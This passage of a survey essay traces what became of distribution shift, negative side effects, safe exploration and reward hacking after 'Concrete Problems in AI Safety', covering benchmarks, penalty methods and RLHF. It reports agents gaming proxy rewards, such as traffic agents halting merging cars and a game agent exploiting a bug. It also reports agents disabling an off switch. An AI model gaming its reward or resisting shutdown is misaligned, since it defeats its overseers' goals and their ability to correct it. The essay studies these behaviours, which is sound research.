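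Hendrycks and Dietterich also mention safety in their first sentence on ImageNet-C, where they promise to show which classifiers are "preferable in safety-critical applications". They don't cite the 2016 paper, although the Future of Life Institute funded their work. The ImageNet-C score is a weak guide to accidents because it counts mistaking one breed of dog for another as much as mistaking a lorry for a bridge, and gives each kind of image damage equal weight, however common it is in practice. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objects that ImageNet-C lacks blocked views and shifted or rotated images, and proposes a broader set. Hendrycks and Dietterich had put shifts and rotations in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures how often tiny changes to an image make a network change its answer.

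### Confidence on damaged data

Within months, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used these corruptions in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* to test whether a network's confidence still matched its accuracy. Theirs is the one paper of the four that cites "Concrete Problems", for the claim that robustness to distributional shift and to out-of-distribution inputs "is necessary for the safe deployment of machine learning". They wanted to detect falling accuracy so that a system could abstain from a decision. This makes their study the closest of the four to the 2016 argument, although calibration is as much about noticing failure as avoiding it.

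Ovadia and colleagues measure calibration by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about each of 100 pictures and gets 60 right, the gap is 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated but useless if it ignores its input and always reports how common each class is, so they also report other scores that reward informative answers.

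"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" tested several methods on pictures, newsgroup messages and 37 million examples of online advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift increased. A popular correction, temperature scaling, adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data similar to its training data. It worked on undamaged and slightly damaged pictures, but its calibration error rose considerably on more heavily damaged ones. On the advertising data, the probabilities under shift were worse with temperature scaling than without it. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

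A designer who checks calibration only before release could therefore be badly misled, as Amodei and colleagues feared. But the experiments don't use the confidence scores to make decisions, and a mistake in the advertising task would at most cost somebody money.

### Shifts from hospitals and satellites

By 2020 some researchers thought that cartoons and artificial snow were poor substitutes for the shifts that occur in real use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in medicine, ecology and other fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts. They distinguish two settings. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training data. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every group, but some groups are rare, and the score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Some datasets combine the two.

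| Task | What changes | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% accuracy | 70.3% accuracy |
| Flag toxic online comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2% average accuracy | 56.0% accuracy on the worst group |
| Classify land use from satellite pictures | Year and region | 48.6% accuracy | 32.3% accuracy in the worst region |
| Complete computer code | Code repository | 75.4% accuracy | 67.9% accuracy |

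Koh and colleagues then tried three methods designed for shift, all of which had helped little on average in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests. Group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the largest error, raised accuracy on the worst group of comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. The only gain on the other nine datasets was 1.8 points, for CORAL on camera-trap pictures of animals. On the tumour slides, all three methods did worse than ordinary training.

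The WILDS paper takes its problem mainly from the deployment of models, and credits older statistical work, including Shimodaira's on reweighting. It doesn't cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but both papers cite a 2007 study of sentiment in product reviews. WILDS lists the study as an early dataset with shifts, while "Concrete Problems" had suggested it as a possible test for models that estimate their own performance. The papers are also linked through people and funding. Open Philanthropy helped to fund WILDS, which thanks Steinhardt and Hendrycks in its acknowledgements. Percy Liang, a co-author of WILDS, had co-organised the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild workshop.

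The large gaps in the table can't show how often shift does harm, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a driving dataset, for instance, because changes of weather, time and place caused no substantial drop when a model had only to identify which kinds of object were present in each scene. They suspect that shift affects harder driving tasks more, such as locating those objects. Still, driving is a standard example of a safety-critical application, and this dataset did not qualify for the best-known benchmark of realistic shifts.

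| Work | Main source of its problem | Cites the 2016 paper | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Speech and vision research | No | Safety-critical use; Future of Life Institute grant |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Statistics of uncertainty, high-stakes use | Yes | Safe deployment, abstaining when unsure |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Earlier work on domain generalisation | No | A general hope for safer systems |
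| Koh and colleagues | Deployment, older work on dataset shift | No | Open Philanthropy grant |

Judging by the funding and acknowledgements, people who worried about AI accidents thought these benchmarks were worth supporting even when their argument didn't appear in the papers. This connection is weaker than if the benchmarks had grown out of their ideas, and it is harder to see in the text of a paper.

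### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples began separately, with the papers from 2014 and 2015 that Toner and Acharya found at the centre of their robustness clusters. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness. Corruption robustness is a network's average accuracy on inputs with common kinds of damage that are not tailored to that network. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change to an input that an attacker can find within a fixed limit. They also complain that researchers often treat "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing because attacks are such a popular subject.

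A network's accuracy against random changes can be very different from its accuracy against an attacker. If 1% of all small changes to any given picture fool a network, its accuracy is 99% against random changes but zero against an attacker who can find the harmful 1%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites earlier work proving that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Yet defences against attackers sometimes help with ordinary damage too. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, and found that it made slight everyday changes 41% less likely to flip a network's answers.

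Researchers have given two arguments for connecting this literature to safety. Goodfellow's argument, repeated in the 2021 roadmap, is that an agent maximising a learned reward function will seek out that function's mistakes, as an attacker would. No malicious person is involved, so the result is an accident in the 2016 sense, and a good average score offers little protection because the agent's search leads it to the rare failures. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the field, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) compare work on attacks to cybersecurity, which they regard as a normal part of keeping technology safe. Their argument covers far more of the published papers, most of which don't involve reward functions. Goodfellow's argument gives a reason to expect the problem to grow as agents become better at searching.

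### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose two models read 100 tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Model A gets 75 right and refers none to a pathologist. Model B gets 70 right but refers 35 slides, including 25 of its 30 mistakes. Model A scores five points higher on the WILDS measure. If the pathologist reads the referred slides correctly, using B results in 5 wrong diagnoses and using A results in 25. Amodei and colleagues would have preferred B if the hospital had a pathologist with enough time.

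Average accuracy also treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, although their consequences for the patient are quite different. Accuracy on the worst group is better in one respect, because good results for other groups can't hide that group's bad ones. It also brings in fairness, which the 2016 paper had set aside, and identifies people whom a failure would affect. But somebody has to name the groups in advance, and the 2016 paper was also concerned with conditions that no designer had thought of.

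The most important part of the safety problem missing from the WILDS benchmark is agents whose actions affect what they observe next. Koh and colleagues restrict WILDS to cases where the data don't depend on the model, and leave feedback loops to other researchers. This excludes the example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" of an autonomous system that overloads a power grid because it misreads demand. It also excludes Krueger's household robot, which wakes its owner early to make a prediction easier.

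There is a good case, however, that these benchmarks are the concrete experiments Amodei and colleagues asked for. The 2016 paper called for stress tests on distributions substantially different from the training data. For the speech experiment, they wanted "well-calibrated results (if not necessarily good results)", and they said that a single method that worked across speech, text and vision would inspire confidence. Ovadia and colleagues ran nearly that experiment with pictures, text and advertisements. It would be odd to blame researchers for diluting the proposal when they did much of what it recommended, whether or not they had read it.

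This defence works better for individual experiments than for the programme. Amodei and colleagues also wanted models that could estimate their own performance on new distributions without labels, and they proposed an agent that interprets speech as part of a larger task and learns how to respond to its own transcription errors. None of the four benchmarks contains such an agent. The benchmark results make one more desirable, because if special training adds almost nothing to accuracy under shift, a designer who wants fewer accidents has to rely more on detection and cautious responses. Larger networks did help in several tests, but anyone building a more capable system would want them anyway.

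### Distribution shift in 2025

By 2025 some researchers counted much of this work as AI safety, whatever its origin. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches completed in November 2023, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest type is "noise and outliers", and one of its two leading examples is the ImageNet-C paper. The second smallest is "non-stationary distributions", the type closest to the 2016 term. One of its two examples is domain-adversarial training, a method that predates the 2016 paper and appears in its reference list.

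For distributional shift, the more visible change is that the meaning of "AI safety" expanded to include reliability work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh deliberately favour this broader meaning because they think that identifying the field with existential risk drives away people who work on other dangers. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but a sentence about safety-critical applications, which is easy to add, may be enough to qualify a paper.

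Language models fit the benchmark definitions poorly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh file one of the review's leading examples, a paper on training language models with human feedback to follow instructions, under "lack of control enforcement", not under shifting distributions. One difficulty is that domain generalisation requires test domains that are absent from the training data. Outsiders can rarely establish that a given kind of text was absent when a company has trained a model on a large part of the public internet. Koh and colleagues could establish this for code completion in WILDS because they had divided the repositories themselves.

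Agents built on language models introduce the feedback that WILDS excludes, because their actions affect their later inputs. When an agent edits files and runs commands, a small early mistake can lead to conditions that appeared in neither its training nor its test set. The agent may also complete every step competently while pursuing something its user didn't want, and measuring accuracy against a fixed list of right answers would not reveal this.

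## What happened to negative side effects and safe exploration?

Negative side effects and safe exploration arise only with agents that act on their surroundings, and benchmarks for distribution shift mostly leave out such agents. After 2016, the term "negative side effects" was used mainly by a small group of safety researchers, who kept its 2016 meaning almost intact. Researchers in an established field already used the term "safe exploration", and there "safe" came to mean that a numerical measure of unsafe behavior stays below a limit.

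### A visible reward and a hidden score

In 2017, Leike and colleagues built test environments for eight safety problems, including negative side effects and safe exploration. Each environment, called a gridworld, is a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent typically earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. They chose the eight problems with very powerful future systems in mind, and left out scalable oversight because they found it hard to express on a grid.

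Every environment has two scoring rules. The reward function supplies the points that the agent learns from. The performance function, which the agent never sees, measures what the designer wanted, including safety. In half of the environments the two rules differ, to imitate a designer who forgot to include something in the reward. Leike and colleagues call these specification problems. In the other half, the robustness problems, the two rules are the same, and the difficulty has another source.

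Side effects are a specification problem in this scheme. In the test environment, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways to a spot where the agent can still push it back. The visible reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the hidden score deducts 10 points if it is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall.

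"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) classifies safe exploration as a robustness problem. In its test environment, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is still learning. The robot receives its distance from the water at every step.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. Both learned to collect the visible reward regardless of whether they could move the box back. Both also learned to cross the island, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither had a mechanism for using their distance from the water. A better algorithm could use that distance, but better learning alone would not stop an agent from moving the box irreversibly, since nothing the agent observes indicates that the box matters.

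Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should give specification problems, such as side effects, higher priority than robustness problems. They argue that a more robust agent usually earns more reward, so ordinary training tends to improve robustness, but an agent with a faulty reward function has no incentive to correct it.

### The price of a broken vase

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) noted that a designer can penalize a robot for breaking a particular vase, but asked what to do when a building contains many things the robot could damage, including electrical sockets and walls. The paper suggested that side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so one general penalty might work for both.

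Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built such a penalty at DeepMind from two parts. The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, and the deviation measure says how far the agent has moved the world from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets how much side effects matter and $d$ is the deviation. Their measure, relative reachability, is

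$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states. $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version, $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there eventually and 0 if it can't, so $d$ is the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach.

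For example, a room with ten squares where a robot can stand and one vase, either intact or broken, has 20 possible states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 20, since it could break the vase later. Once it breaks the vase, it can never reach the ten states in which the vase is intact, so $d$ is 10/20, or 0.5. With $\beta$ at 10, the penalty for breaking it is 5 points. If the route through the vase saves two steps worth one point each, the robot scores higher by going around it.

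A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, which is irreversible. But a reward of 50 for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them, so the robot goes ahead. An absolute ban on irreversible actions would stop the robot from breaking a vase, but it would also stop it from making the omelette.

Some earlier methods for safe exploration checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state. A penalty based on that check reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so a robot that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty. Relative reachability improves on this by penalizing later breakages too, but each one adds less than the one before. In a room with two vases and 40 states, breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, and breaking the other makes only another quarter unreachable. In a room with ten vases, breaking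 the last would add about a thousandth of the maximum penalty, although it presumably matters as much to its owner as the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them. That might correct the problem, but the agent would have to learn those values from people.

The choice of baseline also causes unwanted behaviour. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, a penalised agent takes the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. Another environment rewards the agent for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

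A stepwise baseline avoids both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline, relative reachability performed well on the sushi, vase and box environments. But the baseline still depends on inaction being harmless. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalized for spilling coffee on its seats, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

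For each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one with the best hidden performance, which favored the method. A designer in a real building has no hidden score to consult, so the results show that a good setting exists but not that a designer could find it. Exact relative reachability also requires the agent to track the route between every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids.

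### Random goals

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. The penalty is the sum of how much an action changes the agent's ability to score well on each, compared with doing nothing.

The extra reward functions can be random. A factory robot that smashes equipment becomes worse at almost any goal that involves the factory, including the one its designer intended. If the robot preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals, it often preserves its ability to pursue the intended one, even if nobody has told it what that is. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random functions in their gridworlds, but found that five could be enough.

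Their penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when an agent expects to be shut down, because disabling its off switch would let it pursue every goal better, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalty with an off switch and found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted any change. The simplest version of AUP, which compares only the next step, also failed the off-switch test because most of the benefit of disabling the switch comes later.

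Research on side effects thus moved closer to the fear of machines that resist correction. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the AUP paper, refers directly to this fear in its title.

### From toy rooms to SafeLife

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment with obstacles such as vases, rearranged at random in every episode so that agents could not memorise them. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the Partnership on AI, came close to this, with simulated living cells in place of vases.

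The cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which fall apart when it disturbs them. At the end of an episode, the benchmark compares the green cells with the arrangement that would have developed without the agent.

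Wainwright and Eckersley argue that a safe agent should avoid side effects that nobody listed in advance. They therefore call it "cheating" to deduct points for damage to green cells, although this would easily teach an agent to protect them. The agents they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, completed their tasks but caused large side effects.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They trained a small network to compress what the agent saw into a single number and used that number as the only extra reward, because random reward functions would have been too hard to learn from such complicated boards. The table compares the result with PPO.

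| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% |
| Build patterns while random new cells appear | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

The last row is the most impressive because it comes from the most chaotic task. On the three calmer tasks, a crude penalty for any change from the starting state did roughly as well as AUP or better on side effects, though it tended to earn less reward. On the chaotic task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. This supports what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned in 2016, that such an agent will resist natural change.

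Turner and his co-authors trained and tested the agents on the same eight boards. With more boards, side effects tended to increase, though even AUP's worst settings did better than PPO. A very heavy penalty made the agent stop moving.

This work keeps the safety meaning by all three questions set out earlier. Turner and his co-authors name harms that range from broken equipment to "potential future AI systems which negatively transform the world", and their metric counts the disturbance itself. Its weakness is that green cells have little connection to anything people care about.

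### A small literature and a separate one

These papers had a modest presence at the main conferences. DeepMind released the work on relative reachability as a preprint, and the first AUP paper appeared in 2020 at a conference on AI, ethics and society. NeurIPS accepted the SafeLife experiments with AUP the same year, along with *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which gives the agent extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable.

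The main proposals for measuring side effects came from a small group of people who were reading each other's work. The acknowledgements in the paper on future tasks list Alexander Turner, Carroll Wainwright and Stuart Armstrong as having commented on drafts, and those in the paper on relative reachability also name Turner and Armstrong.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on the side-effect signal that SafeLife can supply during training, then reuses what that agent has learned on other tasks. This is close to the 2016 suggestion that an impact penalty could be learned over many tasks and transferred between them. In a real office, however, there is no such signal unless someone has already decided what counts as damage.

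Outside this circle, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft Research, wrote *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), which traces side effects to the agent's limited knowledge rather than to the objective, as Amodei and colleagues had. Every model of a complicated setting leaves something out, so an agent that plans with one will sometimes cause unexpected damage. This could happen even with a well-chosen objective.

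They describe the aim as better "safety and reliability" and connect the subject's growth to the spread of deployed AI systems. This brings the term closer to everyday engineering. It still refers to undesirable consequences of an agent's actions, not a low benchmark score, so it has changed less than "distribution shift" did.

Nobody seems to have counted the papers on side effects published since 2023, so it is hard to say whether the subject shrank or continued under other names. At least one paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), applies the AUP penalty to language-model agents, but it presents the result as scalable oversight.

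### Safe exploration as a cost limit

Safe exploration already had a research community before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. Moldovan and Abbeel had presented work on it at ICML in 2012. In 2016, NIPS published another paper with "safe exploration" in its title, by Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause. Several researchers in this field already expressed safety as a constraint.

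The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. $J_R$ is the agent's expected total reward, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the cost limit the designer chooses.

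Suppose a delivery robot is allowed at most 2 collisions per day. One policy makes 90 deliveries with 6 collisions, another makes 80 with 2, and a third makes 40 with none. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first. Constrained reinforcement learning picks the second and treats it as safe. The third policy gets no credit for its extra caution, because having fewer collisions than the limit doesn't improve a policy's score.

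A common way to train such an agent is to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and to adjust $\lambda$ during training. It rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when the cost is under it, so the designer doesn't have to guess the price of a collision. The expression looks much like the side-effect penalties, which also subtract a multiple of some harm from the reward. The difference is in where the harm comes from. With AUP, the agent calculates it from random goals. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer writes it down.

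In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei proposed this form as the standard for safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of test environments, through OpenAI. Amodei had also co-written the 2016 paper, so its link to the benchmark is unusually direct. Safety Gym has three simulated robots and three tasks, such as reaching a goal or pushing a box, at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 standard environments.

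A robot incurs a cost for each step on which it touches an obstacle or enters a dangerous zone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the limit at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that counted as safe could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Standard algorithms with an adjustable $\lambda$ kept to the limit more reliably than constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method that Achiam and others had designed for the purpose. The three researchers also recorded the cost over all of training, since an agent that ends up within the limit may have done a great deal of damage while learning.

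A successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in the NeurIPS 2023 datasets and benchmarks track. Jiaming Ji and colleagues added tasks with several agents and tasks in which the robot sees only camera images. They also released a library of 16 algorithms, which suggests how much work on this form of the problem had accumulated.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a vase to represent all the things a designer forgets to mention. Safety Gym also includes a vase as an obstacle, but its designers explicitly penalize the robot for touching it. "Concrete Problems" had set that case aside as easy.

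### Does a cost limit assume the hard part?

There is a good argument that constrained reinforcement learning does what the 2016 paper asked. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed, among promising approaches to safe exploration, methods that use separate functions for safety and performance and train the agent to stay within safety limits with high probability. It also called for a suite of toy environments with pitfalls that a careful agent could predict. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017), a set of tests meant for very powerful systems, includes an island environment that also defines safety by a separate function.

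Many real dangers are known in advance, too. A robot arm's joints can take only so much force, and an engineer can easily measure a collision. A factory manager can also more easily say how many collisions a month are tolerable than how many finished products one collision is worth. Safety Gym's cost metric tracks harm better than the usual benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection do, because a lower cost means fewer simulated accidents.

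The objection is that someone has to write the cost function, which may be most of the problem. Krakovna and colleagues say that constraints work well "if we know exactly what the agent must avoid". Turner and colleagues add in the 2019 paper that a safe learning method can still converge to arbitrarily bad behaviour if the objective is wrong. If the cost function penalises a robot for breaking vases but not for ruining carpets, the robot may learn to stay within its cost limit while it ruins the carpets.

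How damaging this is depends on which part of the 2016 paper is used as the definition. In the overview, Amodei and colleagues assume the right objective when they describe safe exploration, so a known cost is part of the problem as they set it. The ruined carpet is a side effect, which they list as a separate problem. But in the section on safe exploration, they warn that nobody can list every possible failure for something like a power grid, and a cost function that has to name the failures does not remove that difficulty. I think the overview supports the researchers who adopted the constrained form, while the later section shows why their success covers only part of the original worry.

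Two other weaknesses would remain even with a perfect cost function. One is that the limit applies to the average cost across episodes. A Safety Gym robot that does something unsafe on 25 steps in every episode meets the limit, and so does one that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and is unsafe on all 1,000 steps of the fortieth. If the cost stands for scratches, the two robots are equally good, but if a long run of unsafe steps can destroy a plant, the second is far worse. Some researchers replace the average with a criterion that gives more weight to the worst episodes, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had also recommended.

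The other weakness is that an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has to do harmful things to learn that they are harmful. Amodei and colleagues compare two ways of learning about tigers, buying a tiger and buying a book about them. An agent that starts from nothing in Safety Gym learns the first way, making many dangerous mistakes before it meets its limit. Those mistakes are harmless in a simulator, and the 2016 paper recommended learning about danger in simulation before acting cautiously in the real world. But a good final score shows only that the agent has learned to behave safely, and tells us much less about whether it could have learned this without the dangerous mistakes.

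A designer could combine the two lines of research by setting limits for known dangers and adding a general penalty for the rest. Both AUP papers describe their penalty as compatible with methods for safe learning, and the 2020 paper notes that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training.

The known cost probably also helped safe exploration spread. Anyone with a new algorithm can run it in Safety Gym, plot reward and cost against the limit, and compare the curves with earlier ones. A test of side effects works only if researchers agree not to train on what it measures, which is why Wainwright and Eckersley had to rule out penalties aimed at green cells. This restriction better reflects the position of a designer who doesn't know which side effects to penalize, but it makes the test more awkward to use as a competitive benchmark.

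## How did reward hacking and scalable oversight become common terms?

When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, reward hacking and scalable oversight had been studied much less than safe exploration, which already had researchers, algorithms and a standard mathematical form. Amodei and colleagues therefore described their treatment of both as exploratory. Neither term seems to have spread far for about five years. Then companies began to train language models on human feedback. This method relies on a learned approximation of human judgement, so many more researchers encountered a problem that already had a name.

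The evidence for this timing is indirect, since nobody seems to have counted how often either phrase was used each year. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) provide the best single piece of evidence in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. To their knowledge, the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking was a paper at ICLR 2022, almost six years after the term appeared in "Concrete Problems", though they mention earlier work on the closely related "reward corruption".

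Even then, the wording was unsettled. NeurIPS published the paper by Skalse and colleagues as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but its abstract still uses the term "reward hacking". The abstract of the version presented at ICML the same year uses "reward gaming" instead, and "ungameable" for a safe proxy.

Growth figures for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are consistent with this account. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history posted on LessWrong, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Reinforcement learning as a whole grew more slowly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 138 papers on it at five large conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025. These figures don't measure use of the two phrases, since a paper on RLHF need not mention either. The case is weaker still for scalable oversight, which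 workshop organisers left out of their calls up to 2022 and which remains a small subject at the main conferences.

### How human feedback becomes a score

RLHF has three steps. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices by giving each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

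$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this step. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart, so $\beta$ sets how strongly the training discourages drift.

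*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, dates the use of RLHF on language models to 2019. The 2016 paper had proposed something very similar for scalable oversight, which was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever nobody has time to check. Amodei and colleagues also warned that such easily obtained signals would make reward hacking worse, and RLHF did become the main setting for reward hacking. Most people who use the method today call it RLHF, so much of the 2016 idea of scalable oversight spread without its name.

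### Two policies in opposite orders

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy, meaning the reward that a system actually receives in place of the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true average return of policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return on the proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable if two policies exist such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

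In other words, the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

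The first policy scores higher under the proxy, but the owner would prefer the second, so this proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of any two sets of rooms, so it is unhackable.

That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, which earns one point on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. It averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two measures again rank the robots differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. For any finite set of policies, however, less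 trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

The definition describes a possible result of optimisation rather than a certain one. It doesn't mention harm, so a failure as minor as an unswept kitchen qualifies. Skalse and colleagues were nevertheless motivated by safety. They write that failures in autonomous vehicles or trading systems could be catastrophic, and conclude that learned reward functions may be better treated as aids to training than as specifications to maximise.

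Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a test which almost every proxy fails is too restrictive. They require that a proxy be reasonable to begin with, which means that it correlates with the true reward for the behaviour of some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives their condition for such a proxy to be hackable as

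$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\pi^*_{\tilde{r}}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy $\tilde{r}$. On this view reward hacking means ending up worse off than before the optimisation, which is closer to how most people would use the word.

### Bigger agents, worse results

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", also co-wrote the ICLR paper that Skalse and colleagues credited as the first on the subject, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different abilities on the faulty rewards, mainly by changing the size of the network, and measured the true reward separately.

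In one traffic task, the true aim is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto a motorway with little disruption, but large ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway and one merging car all travel 10 kilometres at 50 km/h, so that every trip takes 12 minutes. If the merging car waits, the other 20 can travel at 60 km/h, and the average speed rises to about 57 km/h even counting the stationary car. But if that car waits for two hours, the average commute rises to about 16 minutes.

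The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it fell suddenly, when agents above some level of ability switched to a different strategy. A developer watching the trend among smaller agents would have had no warning, so Pan and colleagues also proposed a test for detecting such aberrant policies. But in Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, better agents survived longer and also scored more true points, although some found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

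This is one of the clearest cases of the safety meaning in the literature. The tasks include managing a patient's blood sugar, the agent's capability is the variable, and the metric is the true objective.

### The curve that rises and falls

Pan and colleagues wrote their faulty rewards by hand, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied unintended faults. John Schulman was another of the six people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He and his colleagues call the effect "overoptimization" in their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which was published at ICML 2023.

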